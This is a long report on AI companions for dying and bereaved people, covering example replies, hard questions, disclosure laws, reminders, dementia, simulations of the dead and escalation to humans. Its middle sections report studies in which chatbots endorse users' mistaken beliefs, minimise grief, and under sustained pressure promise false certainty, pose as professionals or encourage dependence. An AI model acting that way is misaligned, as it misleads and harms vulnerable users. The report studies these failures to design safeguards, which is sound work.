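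Human clinicians also avoid direct words for death. In meetings with the families of critically ill infants, "die", "death", "dying" and "stillborn" made up only 8% of references to death, according to *Characterizing the Language Used to Discuss Death in Family Meetings*. Ekberg and colleagues found that talk about death is often indirect by default, and they advise clinicians to mirror the patient's language as long as it doesn't hide what is going to happen. An AI listener should never break the news, so it can follow a simpler rule. If the user writes "dying", the reply should not replace it with a softer word.

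These rules describe what experienced clinicians do and teach, but there is much less evidence that patients fare better as a result. Ekberg and colleagues avoid recommending scripted phrases, and some doctors who tried PAL found the NURSE framework too rigid. A chatbot that begins every reply with "It sounds like you are" will soon irritate people.

### A poor reply and a better one

Suppose a woman types late one evening: "The chemo has stopped working. I'm dying and I can't tell my son."

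A poor reply would be: "I completely understand how you feel. Stay hopeful, because many people outlive their doctors' predictions! It's important to be honest with your son. Choose a quiet time, start with the facts and let him ask questions. How old is he? Which chemotherapy were you on?"

A better reply would be: "You've said you're dying and that you can't tell your son. That sounds hard. Do you want to talk about him, or leave it there for tonight?" If she says she doesn't know how to begin, the system could write: "Would you like to try a first sentence here? You could also ask your nurse to be with you when you tell him."

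The better version acknowledges the difficulty without claiming to share it. It drops the remark about outliving predictions because the system has no grounds for offering that hope. It attributes the word "dying" to her, so it neither confirms nor disputes the prognosis. It gives no advice about her son until she shows that she wants help, and even then only offers it. It omits the questions about his age and her chemotherapy because the answers would not help her at that moment. The one remaining question lets her stop. The second reply also brings in the nurse, who can be in the room when the boy starts to cry.

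### Three hard requests

Doctors find "How long have I got?" hard to answer. Mannix (2026), who worked for many years in palliative care, notes in *Anticipating, recognising and talking about dying* that their estimates are sometimes too long and sometimes too short. An AI listener that has only what the patient has typed to go on should not give a number or hint at one. But replying "Please ask your doctor" and changing the subject would leave her alone with the question. Mannix treats a patient's mention of dying as the beginning of a conversation, and explores the worry before correcting anything. The system can say that it doesn't know, ask what brought the question up and offer to help her word it for the nurse. She may really want to know whether she will live to see a wedding in June, and her care team can help her plan for that.

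Some patients want to know what dying is usually like. Mannix has seen a calm description bring great relief, and she asks permission before giving one. A generative system would do well to use a script here. It can ask whether the patient wants to know, then show a text or film that clinicians have approved.

A widow who asks "Is he at peace?" may be asking about heaven or about her husband's last hours. Answering "yes" would claim knowledge the system doesn't have, and "nobody can know" is honest but could hurt her. VitalTalk teaches clinicians to begin with "I wish", which lets them side with the patient without denying the facts. The system might reply, "I wish I could tell you. What would being at peace mean for him?" If she answers in the language of her faith, the system can use her words without claiming they are true, and suggest a chaplain or someone from her congregation. If she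 is worried about the noise of his breathing, the nurse who looked after him can probably explain it.

When a patient on chemotherapy asks "Should I stop treatment?", she is asking for a medical recommendation, one of the tasks the Wisconsin guidance puts in its highest risk group. The system should not answer yes or no, but it can ask what has made her think of stopping and what she hopes more time would allow. It can then help her write down questions for her doctors, such as how they would treat her symptoms without chemotherapy. It should also tell her not to stop any medicine before talking to them, because stopping some medicines suddenly is dangerous. She may also be expressing a wish to die sooner, in which case she needs to talk to a human.

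### Agreement, false hope and long conversations

An AI companion may respond with sympathy or agreement to a son who believes he killed his mother by consenting to morphine, and the two may sound alike. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) analyses nearly 9,000 GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit posts and distinguishes between soothing the user, reframing the problem and endorsing the user's view. Endorsement appeared mainly as agreement with the user's interpretation of events and moral judgements, not as more emotional language. Telling the model to act as a friend or a therapist changed the balance of the three. Users' preferences do not always reveal this kind of agreement, so good ratings in an app do not rule it out.

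If the system replied, "It must be terrible to know you did that," it would endorse the son's belief. Telling him flatly that the morphine was harmless would be kinder, but it would be a medical claim about a patient the system has no information about. The system could instead tell him that other relatives have had the same fear, ask what the nurses said at the time, and suggest that he ask the team to go through what happened.

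False hope often takes the form of cheerfulness. *Incongruent Positivity* (2025) examines how two small models, fine-tuned on emotional conversations, reply to posts about grief and requests for advice. In the versions trained on strong emotions, an automatic classifier found language that minimised the problem in 53.4% of one model's replies to severe concerns and 62.1% of the other's replies to mild ones. These models are far weaker than current commercial ones, so the rates are mainly a warning that training on emotional material is not enough to stop a model from minimising grief.

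A companion can also be too sympathetic. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) warns that constant affirmation can crowd out planning and gentle correction. The model it examines tended to overestimate users' distress and rarely rated it as absent. A companion with the same tendency could respond with comfort when a dying man wants to talk about football.

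Models become more likely to cross limits as conversations get longer. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3 with 50 simulated psychiatric patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. When the patients followed a fixed path of rising pressure, the models crossed a limit in 87.3% of conversations, on average at turn 9.2. When the patients adapted to each reply, the models did so in 88% of conversations, but sooner, on average at turn 4.6. About half of the breaches were false certainty, such as promising the user would definitely be fine. About a fifth involved taking on a professional role, and an eighth encouraged dependence or an exclusive relationship. Direct medical advice was fairly rare.

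These rates do not predict outcomes for ordinary users. The researchers designed the patients to put pressure on the systems, and another AI model, GPT-5.2, both played the patients and judged the replies. Newer systems may do better, and none of the profiles was specifically about dying or bereavement. But the pattern matters for an AI companion, because a lonely person can easily reach turn nine on the first evening. It also suggests that designers are guarding against the wrong things. Woebot's rules forbade medical advice and diagnosis but not "I'll always be here" or "you'll be fine", the promises a frightened person is most likely to ask for.

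### Readability, memory and privacy

*Performance of Three Conversational Artificial Intelligence Agents in Defining End-of-Life Care Terms* (2025) appears to be the published version of the tests that Admane described to Beresford. On average, the definitions from ChatGPT, Bard and Bing required about 14 years of schooling to read. Current models can write much more simply, but designers have to ask them to and check the result with tired, ill people.

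With stored notes, a breathless patient does not have to explain her diagnosis every evening, but the notes go out of date. If they still list a husband as living, the system may ask cheerfully after him the week after his funeral. Notes can also record a user's worst thoughts as facts. If the software writes "caused his mother's death" instead of "feels guilty about his mother's death", it will start every later conversation assuming that he did cause it. Notes should therefore be dated and record beliefs as beliefs, and users should be able to correct or delete them. Starting each day with a short summary instead of the whole conversation might also keep the system's limits from weakening as quickly, though this needs testing.

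Privacy conflicts with safety, because somebody has to read a conversation to notice that it has gone wrong. Woebot's team read every generated reply. The avatar's operators looked in on each patient about 71 times a day, and Bott reports that patients could ask for privacy only if this was compatible with the safety monitoring that the hospital or the patient's proxy required. Such monitoring is reasonable for a confused patient who might fall out of bed, but a patient who tells the avatar about an old affair may not have considered that they are also telling a stranger.

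Patients often most want privacy from their relatives, who may hold the tablet, know the password and inherit the device. The system should ask early, while the patient can still decide, who may read the conversations and what should happen to them after the death. It should also tell her which concerns it will pass on to the nurse whatever she chooses. To limit the vendor's access, a hospice can run the model on its own equipment, as the ED GOAL-AI team did, or insist on a contract that restricts who reads the conversations, how long the company keeps them and whether it may train models on them. Someone using a general chatbot at home has to rely on the company's own terms and settings.

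### Tests to pass before release

Testers should put the three hard requests to the system in dozens of wordings, including indirect ones such as "Will I see Christmas?" They should do this in the first message, after thirty messages, and a week later, when the system has stored notes about the user. The system should not be released if it gives a prognosis, recommends a treatment, claims to know about the afterlife or makes a promise that nobody can keep.

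Developers can use simulated users to test at scale. *TherapyProbe* (2026) tests a chatbot with 12 clinically based user profiles and searches for the paths that lead to the worst failures, such as encouraging dependency. *FIGS* (2026) uses 500 scenarios in which a simulated user repeats a request, cites personal experience or gently pushes back. Seven of its ten rules cover giving in to the user. The other three require a reply to acknowledge what the user said without inventing worries or overriding the user's decisions, so a system cannot pass by being cold. Developers would have to add their own profiles, such as a son who blames the morphine or a patient who wants to hear that the scan was wrong.

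As with ED GOAL-AI, the 42 trouble-free conversations in Woebot's rehearsal are too few to rule out a rare but dangerous reply. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a thousand goes wrong, testers would need about 3,000 in a row without a failure, and the result would apply only to users like the simulated ones.

Palliative nurses, chaplains and bereaved people should then read a sample of whole conversations without seeing the automatic scores, since an AI judge may miss the same problems as the model it is judging. Other testers should report a death and check that the system stops asking after that person, delete a note and check that it does not return, and pick up the tablet to check what a curious relative could see. If the system passes, a small group of patients can try it with staff who can stop a conversation. The hospice should repeat the tests whenever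 the vendor changes the model, because an update can alter the replies.

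## Telling people that they are talking to a machine

A hospice can decide how thoroughly to test an AI listener, but a growing number of places legally require operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Legislators wrote most of these laws for teenagers and companion apps, and the rules are rather poorly suited to dying and bereaved people.

### New York and California

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. *Section 1700* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a lasting, human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to count. The law does not cover software designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency.

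California's law followed on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give adaptive, human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition depends on what the chatbot can do, whatever its maker intended. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, notes that it may cover multipurpose assistants that are not mainly companions.

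Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. In the table below, New York's terms come from Public.Law's copies of *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) and *Section 1701* (2025), and from the New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025). Washington's come from the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Oregon's come from the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026).

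| | New York | California | Washington | Oregon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice to adults | At the start, at most once a day, then every 3 hours | Only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human | At the start, then every 3 hours | Only if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human |
| Notice to minors | Same as adults | Always, then every 3 hours with a prompt to take a break | At the start, then every hour | Always, then every 3 hours with a prompt to take a break |
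| If a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to the 988 crisis line; intervene further if the thoughts continue |
| Reporting | None | Yearly to the state, from July 2027 | Number of referrals, on the operator's website | Yearly, on a public website |
| Who can sue | Attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day | Anyone injured, for at least $1,000 per violation | Consumers, under the state's Consumer Protection Act | Anyone injured, for at least $1,000 per violation |

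The three-hour rule will rarely affect a bereaved adult. A widow who talks to a companion app for forty minutes each night never reaches three hours. In New York she will see a notice at the start of the evening. In California the company may not have to give her any notice, because a reasonable person who has downloaded an AI companion is unlikely to think it is human. Gluck points out that, even for minors, California's law leaves unclear how long a pause must be to restart the three hours.

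Both states prohibit operators from offering an AI companion without a crisis protocol. New York requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm. California requires them to have a way of preventing the chatbot from producing suicidal content, and to publish details of it. From July 2027, California's operators must also report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The state will publish this data, but it won't include whether users called the phone numbers they were shown.

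The two states also offer users different remedies. A Californian who is injured because an operator broke the law can sue for damages and legal fees. New Yorkers have no such right, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, so they depend on the attorney general to enforce the law. Any fines go to a suicide prevention fund.

### Twelve states, and a ban for children

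By September 2026 twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists those of New York, California and Hawaii as already in force, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington as taking effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Tobey and colleagues write that all twelve also require operators to tell users they are talking to a machine, but the California and Oregon laws require this for an adult user only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

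The states differ more in which chatbots they cover. Most apply their laws only to chatbots that act like humans and keep up a relationship. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require operators to do more for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis, and Oregon calls for clinical expertise to shape that response. Several states forbid chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

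Most of the twelve give minors extra protection. In Washington, for example, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from making a child feel guilty for ending a conversation, prompting the child to return for emotional support, or encouraging exclusive reliance on it. The law doesn't give adults this protection, though a lonely 80-year-old widower could benefit from it too.

New York has since gone well beyond notices for children. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), applies to any generative system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language, including general-purpose chatbots. The system may not suggest to users under 18 that it is human or alive, that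 it feels human emotions, or that it has a personal relationship with them.

A simulation of a dead mother would break those rules with almost every line, so offering one to a child in New York will probably be illegal, even if the mother helped to make it. About half of the children's mental health professionals in Yockel and colleagues' survey would have introduced such a simulation while the parent was still alive.

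The ban may also have an unintended effect on grieving children. A chatbot must not use personal information that a child gave it more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. If a boy writes on Monday that his father has died, the chatbot could suggest on Tuesday that he ask his father for help. It also must not ask about his feelings unprompted. ABC News quotes Gluck's concern that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", a difficulty that grief support illustrates well.

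### Europe and China

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. Providers don't have to do this where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The rule applies whether or not the system is a companion, so it can cover even a single question and answer. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

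The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding but are much more detailed than the American statutes. Under the guidelines, one prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but reminders are likely to be necessary when a system talks with elderly or disabled people, when users may be in emotional distress, or when they may become attached, as with AI companions. Most people who would talk to a machine about dying or grief fit one or more of these descriptions. The system must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused about it.

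The Commission considers several common practices insufficient on their own, including a sentence in the terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", and a bare statement that a system uses large language models. It also warns that people stop noticing disclosures they see too often. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, however, recommends repeating the disclosure several times during use, especially for vulnerable users.

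China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. Providers would have to tell users that they were talking to AI, remind them of this if they showed signs of dependence, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. A human would have to take over if a user spoke explicitly of suicide. Providers could not simulate the relatives of elderly users, so a company could not sell an 80-year-old widow a simulation of her husband. The final rules may differ.

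### AI listeners that fall outside the rules

Article 50 may not cover scripted agents. The European Commission excludes simple rule-based replies, such as out-of-office emails. The Boston counsellor is more complicated because its software combines lines to suit the patient, so a court could decide either way. This matters little in practice, since a patient who taps set answers on a screen to talk to a cartoon is unlikely to think it is a person.

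ED GOAL-AI matters more because it speaks freely in a human-sounding voice. It talks to each patient only once, so it does not sustain a relationship and seems to fall outside the laws of New York, California, Washington and Oregon. Article 50 would cover it, and the laws of the five states with broader definitions might too.

Oregon has two further exemptions that affect dying people. The first covers software that solely supports the care of patients or residents in a facility, so an AI companion could be exempt on a hospice ward but not in a patient's home. The second covers stand-alone voice assistants. California and Washington exempt these only if they neither keep up a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response, but Oregon sets no such condition. A bedside voice assistant is probably the most natural device for someone too weak to type, and in Oregon its maker may have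 no duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. In New York, a company could argue that it designed and marketed its chatbot for research or efficiency, and that the chatbot asks no emotional questions unless the user raises the subject. The argument would be weaker in California, where the exemption covers bots used only for such purposes. A chatbot that remembers a mourner's earlier conversations can probably meet the rest of California's definition.

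Companies that sell simulations of the dead probably fall under most of these laws if the simulation remembers its user. New York's law might not cover a simulation that only answers and never asks how the user is feeling. The rules are looser when a mourner asks a general chatbot to imitate the dead person. The European rules place some duties on organisations that use an AI system, but not on people who use one privately. The provider still has to disclose that the chatbot is AI, but nobody has to disclose that it is imitating a particular person.

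Staff type every word for the animated animals in Bott's hospital study, so a law on AI disclosure hardly applies to them. The Commission also does not require a notice for replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent. These patients need to know that a person, not a machine, is listening and can see them.

### What disclosure protects

A patient needs to know what she is talking to before she decides what to confide. Disclosure also protects her physical safety, because if she believes she has told a nurse about her chest pain, she may wait instead of pressing the call button. The European Commission gives similar reasons for Article 50, which is meant to help people make informed decisions and avoid relying too much on a system.

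Concealing that a companion is software could also damage a user's trust in the people around them. Suppose a dying man talks every evening to someone he takes for a hospice volunteer, and learns in the third week that it was software. He may reasonably wonder what else the staff have not told him. His family might find out only after his death, when nobody can apologise to him. Most of the bereaved people in Empathy's survey wanted to be told when they are talking to a machine.

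Disclosure has a drawback, though, because kind words comfort people less when they think a machine wrote them. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a difficult situation and gave them a reply from either a human or a chatbot. They labelled each reply as human or AI independently of its true source. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, but people felt less heard when the reply was labelled as AI.

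*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote the replies, but participants rated them as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

Neither set of experiments concerned dying or bereaved people in particular, and the penalty could be larger or smaller for them. A man with weeks to live may care more than most about whether anyone has really heard him, or he may be too tired to care. The experiments also provide little evidence about people who have chosen to use a chatbot. A widow who opens ChatGPT at three in the morning knows what it is before she types, so she loses nothing by being told.

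A hospice should give people one clear notice at the start that they are talking to a machine, even though some comfort will be lost. The additional comfort in these findings comes from a false belief that another human being has read the message and cares about it. A hospice that kept up this belief would be getting better ratings by deceiving people who have little time left to find out.

### Reminders may be different

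The experiments with labels show the effect of a notice that corrects or prevents the mistake of taking a machine for a person, but a reminder after three hours usually goes to someone who already knew it was a machine.

In "Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky", a 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo warn that such reminders could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they argue that compulsory reminders are unlikely to do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and could increase the distress of people who are already isolated. According to The Independent, this distress could come from having to think about how separate and different they are from the chatbot they confide in, on top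 of whatever drove them to it.

This might happen in grief. Suppose a man writes that he has had nobody to talk to since his wife died, and a banner required by law then appears, reminding him that he is not talking to a person now either. He already knew that, and the reminder comes at a bad moment.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that some reminders may be useful if designers word and time them carefully, and they want research on when to send them and when to hold them back. According to Michigan State University (2026), they also want research on how reminders affect emotional dependence. They argue that reminders could hurt isolated users, but they don't measure that risk or establish how many of these users would be hurt.

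There is also a reasonable argument for reminders. The chatbot's mistakes helped Li and Lan's participants keep their distance, and a deliberate reminder could do the same without misrepresenting a dead relative. This too is a guess based on interviews. A trial could compare users who saw only the first notice with users who also saw reminders, and measure loneliness, time with other people and attachment to the chatbot over several months.

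Until someone has that evidence, it would be sensible to tie most reminders to events instead of the clock. A system should repeat that it is a machine when the user asks, seems confused, or returns after a long gap, and when another person joins the conversation. The European Commission recommends something similar. Regulators can easily check timed reminders, whereas confusion is a matter of judgement. Operators in New York and Washington must give timed reminders, but the statutes set a maximum interval, so a company can show the reminder early, at a natural pause, and avoid interrupting someone who is describing a death.

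### Why knowing may not be enough

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He later recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was a program, but after exchanging a few lines with it she asked him to leave the room so she could have privacy.

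Mourners have reacted in much the same way. Li and Lan's participant who felt forgiven by her simulated grandmother knew that it was not real, so a notice would have had no false belief to correct. According to a post on the Uehiro practical ethics blog, even a well-designed warning may not override the human tendency to see a mind in a chatbot.

A system also undermines its own notice if the rest of its conversation suggests otherwise, for example if it says once at the start of the evening that it is AI and then spends two hours saying "I missed you" and "I'll always be here". Washington's law is unusual in requiring reasonable measures to prevent output that conflicts with the notice, for adults as well as children. It is unclear whether a court would apply that requirement to "I missed you", which implies that the system has feelings but does not claim that it is human.

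The word "AI" also doesn't make clear whether anyone will read a lonely person's messages or check on her, which is what she most needs to know. A more useful notice would be "Nobody reads these messages. If you stop writing, no one will check on you." A hospice could write, "A nurse reads a summary every morning. At night, use the call button if you need someone." Either notice would be useful even to someone who already knows she is talking to software. The first is bleak, so it belongs in the opening session and the app's settings, where she can take it in, and not in a message at three in the morning. It also might not prevent her from becoming attached.

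### When the standard notice fails

A written banner works for an alert adult who is holding the phone. It can fail for a patient listening with her eyes closed, someone who is confused, a visitor who arrives later, or a user talking to an imitation of her husband. The wording and timing suggested for each case are inferences from the available guidance and evidence, and would need testing with the people concerned.

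#### A voice at the bedside

For voice systems, the European Commission recommends saying aloud at the start that the user is talking to a machine and, where appropriate, repeating this in longer conversations, particularly after an interruption. A musical tone alone is not enough. Sleep counts as an interruption for a dying patient, who may doze off while talking to the tablet, wake in a dark room to the same calm voice and mistake it for the night nurse.

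The system could begin the first conversation of the day with, "Hello, Joan. This is the talking computer from the hospice. I'm not a person. If you want a nurse, press the red button." After any silence of more than about ten minutes, it could probably just say, "It's the computer again, Joan." Both messages are short because a breathless or exhausted patient should not have to listen to a long disclaimer. The system should wait until she has finished speaking, and should not remind her while she is crying.

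Designers can also use a companion's name and voice to show that it is a machine. A companion called "the hospice computer" is harder to mistake for staff than one called Emily. A slightly artificial voice might help too, as long as patients with poor hearing can still understand it. Patients in ED GOAL-AI had a member of the research team beside them, so that study can't show whether people alone with a voice companion would remember that it was a machine.

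#### Delirium and dementia

Someone with dementia may understand a notice that they are talking to a machine and forget it within minutes, and a delirious patient may not understand it at all. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to take the needs of older and disabled people into account, and the Commission wants disclosure whenever a user seems confused about this. That is a good starting point, but it doesn't help if the user still can't understand or remember after several explanations.

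The system could check each time that the patient knows it is a machine by asking, "Can you tell me what I am?" Clinicians similarly ask patients to explain a treatment back to them. The conversation can go on if the patient says "the computer", but if she says "you're my sister", it should not continue without somebody in the room.

When delirium is likely, the safest course is for the companion to stop talking and call the nurse, because a voice without a body could add to the patient's confusion. It could say: "Joan, I'm the computer. I'm going to be quiet now and ask the nurse to come." Bott's results with confused patients don't justify leaving a delirious patient alone with a generative system, because humans chose the avatar's words and watched over the patients.

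Dementia requires more patience, because the confusion will not clear by morning. Suppose a woman asks the voice whether it is her sister, who died years ago. A good answer would be, "No, I'm the computer. You were thinking about your sister. What was she like?" This corrects the mistake briefly and moves on to what she seems to want to talk about. Saying "yes" would be a lie, and saying "No, your sister is dead" might be accurate, but she could experience the news as if for the first time. The system should give the same honest answer every time she asks. If she is calm and doesn't ask, the statement at the start of the conversation is probably enough.

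Some people with dementia take comfort in a doll or a robotic pet. Some carers would object that the truth does her no good, and might say that a machine could likewise let her believe her sister is in the room if that makes her happier. But a doll does not claim to be anyone, whereas a system that says it is her sister could use a belief she can no longer check to persuade her to do things she would do for no one else.

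A patient's relatives may be able to consent to the device for her, but that does not mean she understands what it is. Staff should ask her what she thinks of it while she can still tell them, and remove it if the voice later upsets her, even if the family agreed to it.

#### A relative who joins midway

A son arrives after work and hears a calm voice asking his mother what would matter most to her if time were short. He assumes a doctor is on the line and asks how long she has left. He was still on the train half an hour earlier, when the system disclosed that it was a machine, so he missed it.

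The European rules seem to deal with this case better than the American ones. According to McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*, the draft guidelines apply the disclosure deadline to each person separately, so the son should get his own notice when he first interacts with the system. The New York and Washington statutes require a notice at the beginning of an interaction but don't mention a second person who joins it.

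The device should carry a permanent label, such as "AI, not a person", in letters large enough to read from the doorway. When the system hears a new voice, such as that of a user's visiting son, it could say, "Hello. I'm a computer program, not a member of staff. Joan, would you like me to stop?" The system asks Joan, the user, because the conversation is hers. It should not tell her son what she has said, since she may have been talking about him.

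Software will sometimes fail to detect a new speaker, and it can't identify who is typing if the patient's son picks up the tablet. Hospice staff should therefore explain the device to the family on the first day, as they would explain a syringe driver, the small pump that delivers medicine under the skin.

#### A simulation that speaks as the dead

A widow knows that her husband is dead, so telling her that a simulation of him is not human adds very little. But she may not know whether a particular sentence came from him or from the software, and she can't learn that from a general notice about AI.

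The rule on deep fakes in Article 50 is more relevant. It requires organisations to label AI-generated images, sound or video that resemble a real person and would falsely appear authentic. A cloned voice might qualify, depending on what the listener could be expected to believe. The rule does not cover text, which most of the simulations that researchers have studied with bereaved people used to communicate.

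The notice should come from outside the imitation, in plain text or a different voice. If the simulated husband says "I'm not really here, love", the warning becomes one more thing he seems to have said, and a painful one. At the start, the software could display: "This program imitates David. It writes sentences he never said." It could then mark the lines that come from David's own letters, as Ward suggests, and leave the rest unmarked or show it in another colour.

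Questions about the past or about a dead person's wishes need an additional notice. If a bereaved woman asks whether David would have wanted her to sell the house, the program should show a neutral notice before it answers: "The program does not know what David wanted. It can only guess from what you have told it." Interrupting her would be justified because she may act on the reply. If she is telling David that she is sorry, the notice can wait until the end of the session.

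From January 2027, Washington's law will require operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when somebody asks. A widow may well ask a simulation of her husband, "Is it really you?" A program built to imitate him would tend to say yes, but the law fairly clearly requires a different answer. The software could leave the role and reply in its neutral voice: "No. This is a program that imitates David. Do you want to carry on, or stop for tonight?" Some users will dislike this, and a few may leave for a product that says yes. Some will also carry on as before despite the answer, since people in the Colorado study treated even a third-person narrator as their grandmother.

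## Recognising who needs a human and bringing one in

A widower may know that he is typing to software and still tell it something that only a person can deal with. The most complete form of escalation is a warm handover, in which the system connects the user to a named person or service and confirms that the two have made contact.

### From a signal to a person

Suppose Peter, whose wife died five weeks ago, types late one evening, "I just want to be with her." The system has to recognise that he may be in danger. His words alone don't make that clear, so the system should ask, "A lot of people say that when they miss someone. Are you also thinking about killing yourself?" Many health professionals fear that such a question could give someone the idea. *Talking about desire to die* (Boström, Dojan and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which asking about suicide carried no such risk, though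 it is less certain that this holds when a machine asks.

If Peter answers that he only misses his wife, the conversation can go back to her. If he says yes, the system has to assess how urgent the danger is by finding out whether he has decided how and when, and whether anyone is with him. Two or three questions are enough to choose between an emergency service now and a call from somebody tonight. If he writes that he has already hurt himself, the system should skip the questions and direct him to the emergency services.

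The system then has to choose someone who can deal with this problem at this hour. In a good handover, it offers to place the call, tells Peter who will answer, and passes on a sentence or two so that he doesn't have to start again. It stays in the conversation until someone picks up, and tries the next person on the list if the first doesn't answer.

The recipient may not have read the system's message, so the system should check with Peter or the recipient that they have spoken. The next day it should ask Peter how the call went and whether anyone will ring again. Designers can easily leave out these last two steps, because a demonstration looks finished once the phone number is on the screen.

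Who to bring in depends on the problem. The scheme below is a suggestion based on who does what in palliative and bereavement care, and a hospice would have to add its own contact names and numbers.

| Signal | What the system could ask first | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncontrolled pain or breathlessness | "Is it worse than when the nurse last saw you?" | Hospice nurse line, at once |
| Sudden confusion | Nothing, because the patient may be unable to answer reliably | A clinician, at once |
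| A suicidal plan | "Have you decided how or when?" | Crisis service, or the emergency service if the danger is immediate |
| Spiritual distress | "Would you like to talk to someone about that?" | Chaplain, or someone from the user's own faith |
| Disabling grief that persists | "What is an ordinary day like for you now?" | Grief specialist, if necessary through the family doctor |
| Ordinary sorrow | "Do you want to tell me about her?" | Nobody |

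A single helpline would serve most of these people badly. A crisis counsellor can't adjust a morphine dose, and an ambulance crew may take a breathless man to hospital when he wanted to die at home. The last row matters as much as the others because family and friends meet most bereaved people's needs.

### Why keyword detection fails

The simplest way to detect that someone may need a human is to search their messages for words such as "die", "suicide" or "end it". These words are rare enough in most conversations to justify a closer look, but dying people use them all the time. "I'm dying" may be a statement of fact, and "I'm ready to go" may be said calmly. Mourners say they want to be with the dead without intending to act on it. A keyword filter would interrupt all of these people, and it would miss a man who may be planning suicide but writes only that he has given his dog to his sister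 and won't need next month's prescription.

Labelling the emotion in a message instead of searching for words doesn't solve the problem. *EMPATH* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to label 2,478 conversations about grief between Black texters and volunteers at Crisis Text Line, an American text-message service. "Hopeless" was the most common label, at 25% of the texters' messages, while "hopeful" came third at 12.6%, and texters often moved between the two. These texters had contacted a crisis service, so they were probably in worse distress than most mourners. Still, an alarm that responded to hopelessness would go off very often in conversations about grief.

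The model also misclassified some messages in African American English. One texter wrote of feeling alone and having to hide it from the children, and the model labelled the message hopeful, apparently because it mentioned a son who understood. Gong and colleagues believe such errors were too few to change their overall findings. In an alarm system, though, a single error could leave someone without help, and these errors would mostly affect people whose English differs from the model's training text.

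A large language model can do better than either method by using the whole conversation, including what the user said last week. But even an experienced nurse couldn't tell from Peter's one sentence what he meant, so a clarifying question is still necessary.

### The wish to hasten death

A wish to hasten death is a seriously ill person's wish to die sooner, and it ranges from a passing thought to a plan. Researchers often use a narrower definition that Balaguer, Monforte-Royo and colleagues developed with 24 experts in *An International Consensus Definition of the Wish to Hasten Death* (2016). It describes a reaction to suffering in which a patient with a life-threatening condition sees no way out except to bring death forward. The definition excludes people who accept that death is coming and people who hope to die naturally but soon. A woman who says "I'm ready, and I hope it's this week"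 may not meet this definition.

Estimates of how common the desire to die is depend heavily on what researchers ask. *The desire to die in palliative care* (Kremeike, Frerich and colleagues, 2020) describes a 1995 study of 200 patients with advanced cancer, in which 45% had at least an occasional desire to die and almost 10% had a strong and persistent one. In a later survey of 377 cancer patients, 18% had an occasional desire to die and 12% a serious one. (Boström and colleagues give ranges of 12–45% for a temporary desire and 10–18% for a persistent one, seemingly from the same two studies with the 12 and the 18 swapped.) *The Wish to Hasten Death* (Ubeira Amaral, Aguiar and colleagues) gives a range of 2–28% for that wish in advanced cancer. Even at 2%, a hospice that offers an AI listener to a few hundred patients should expect some of them to raise the subject.

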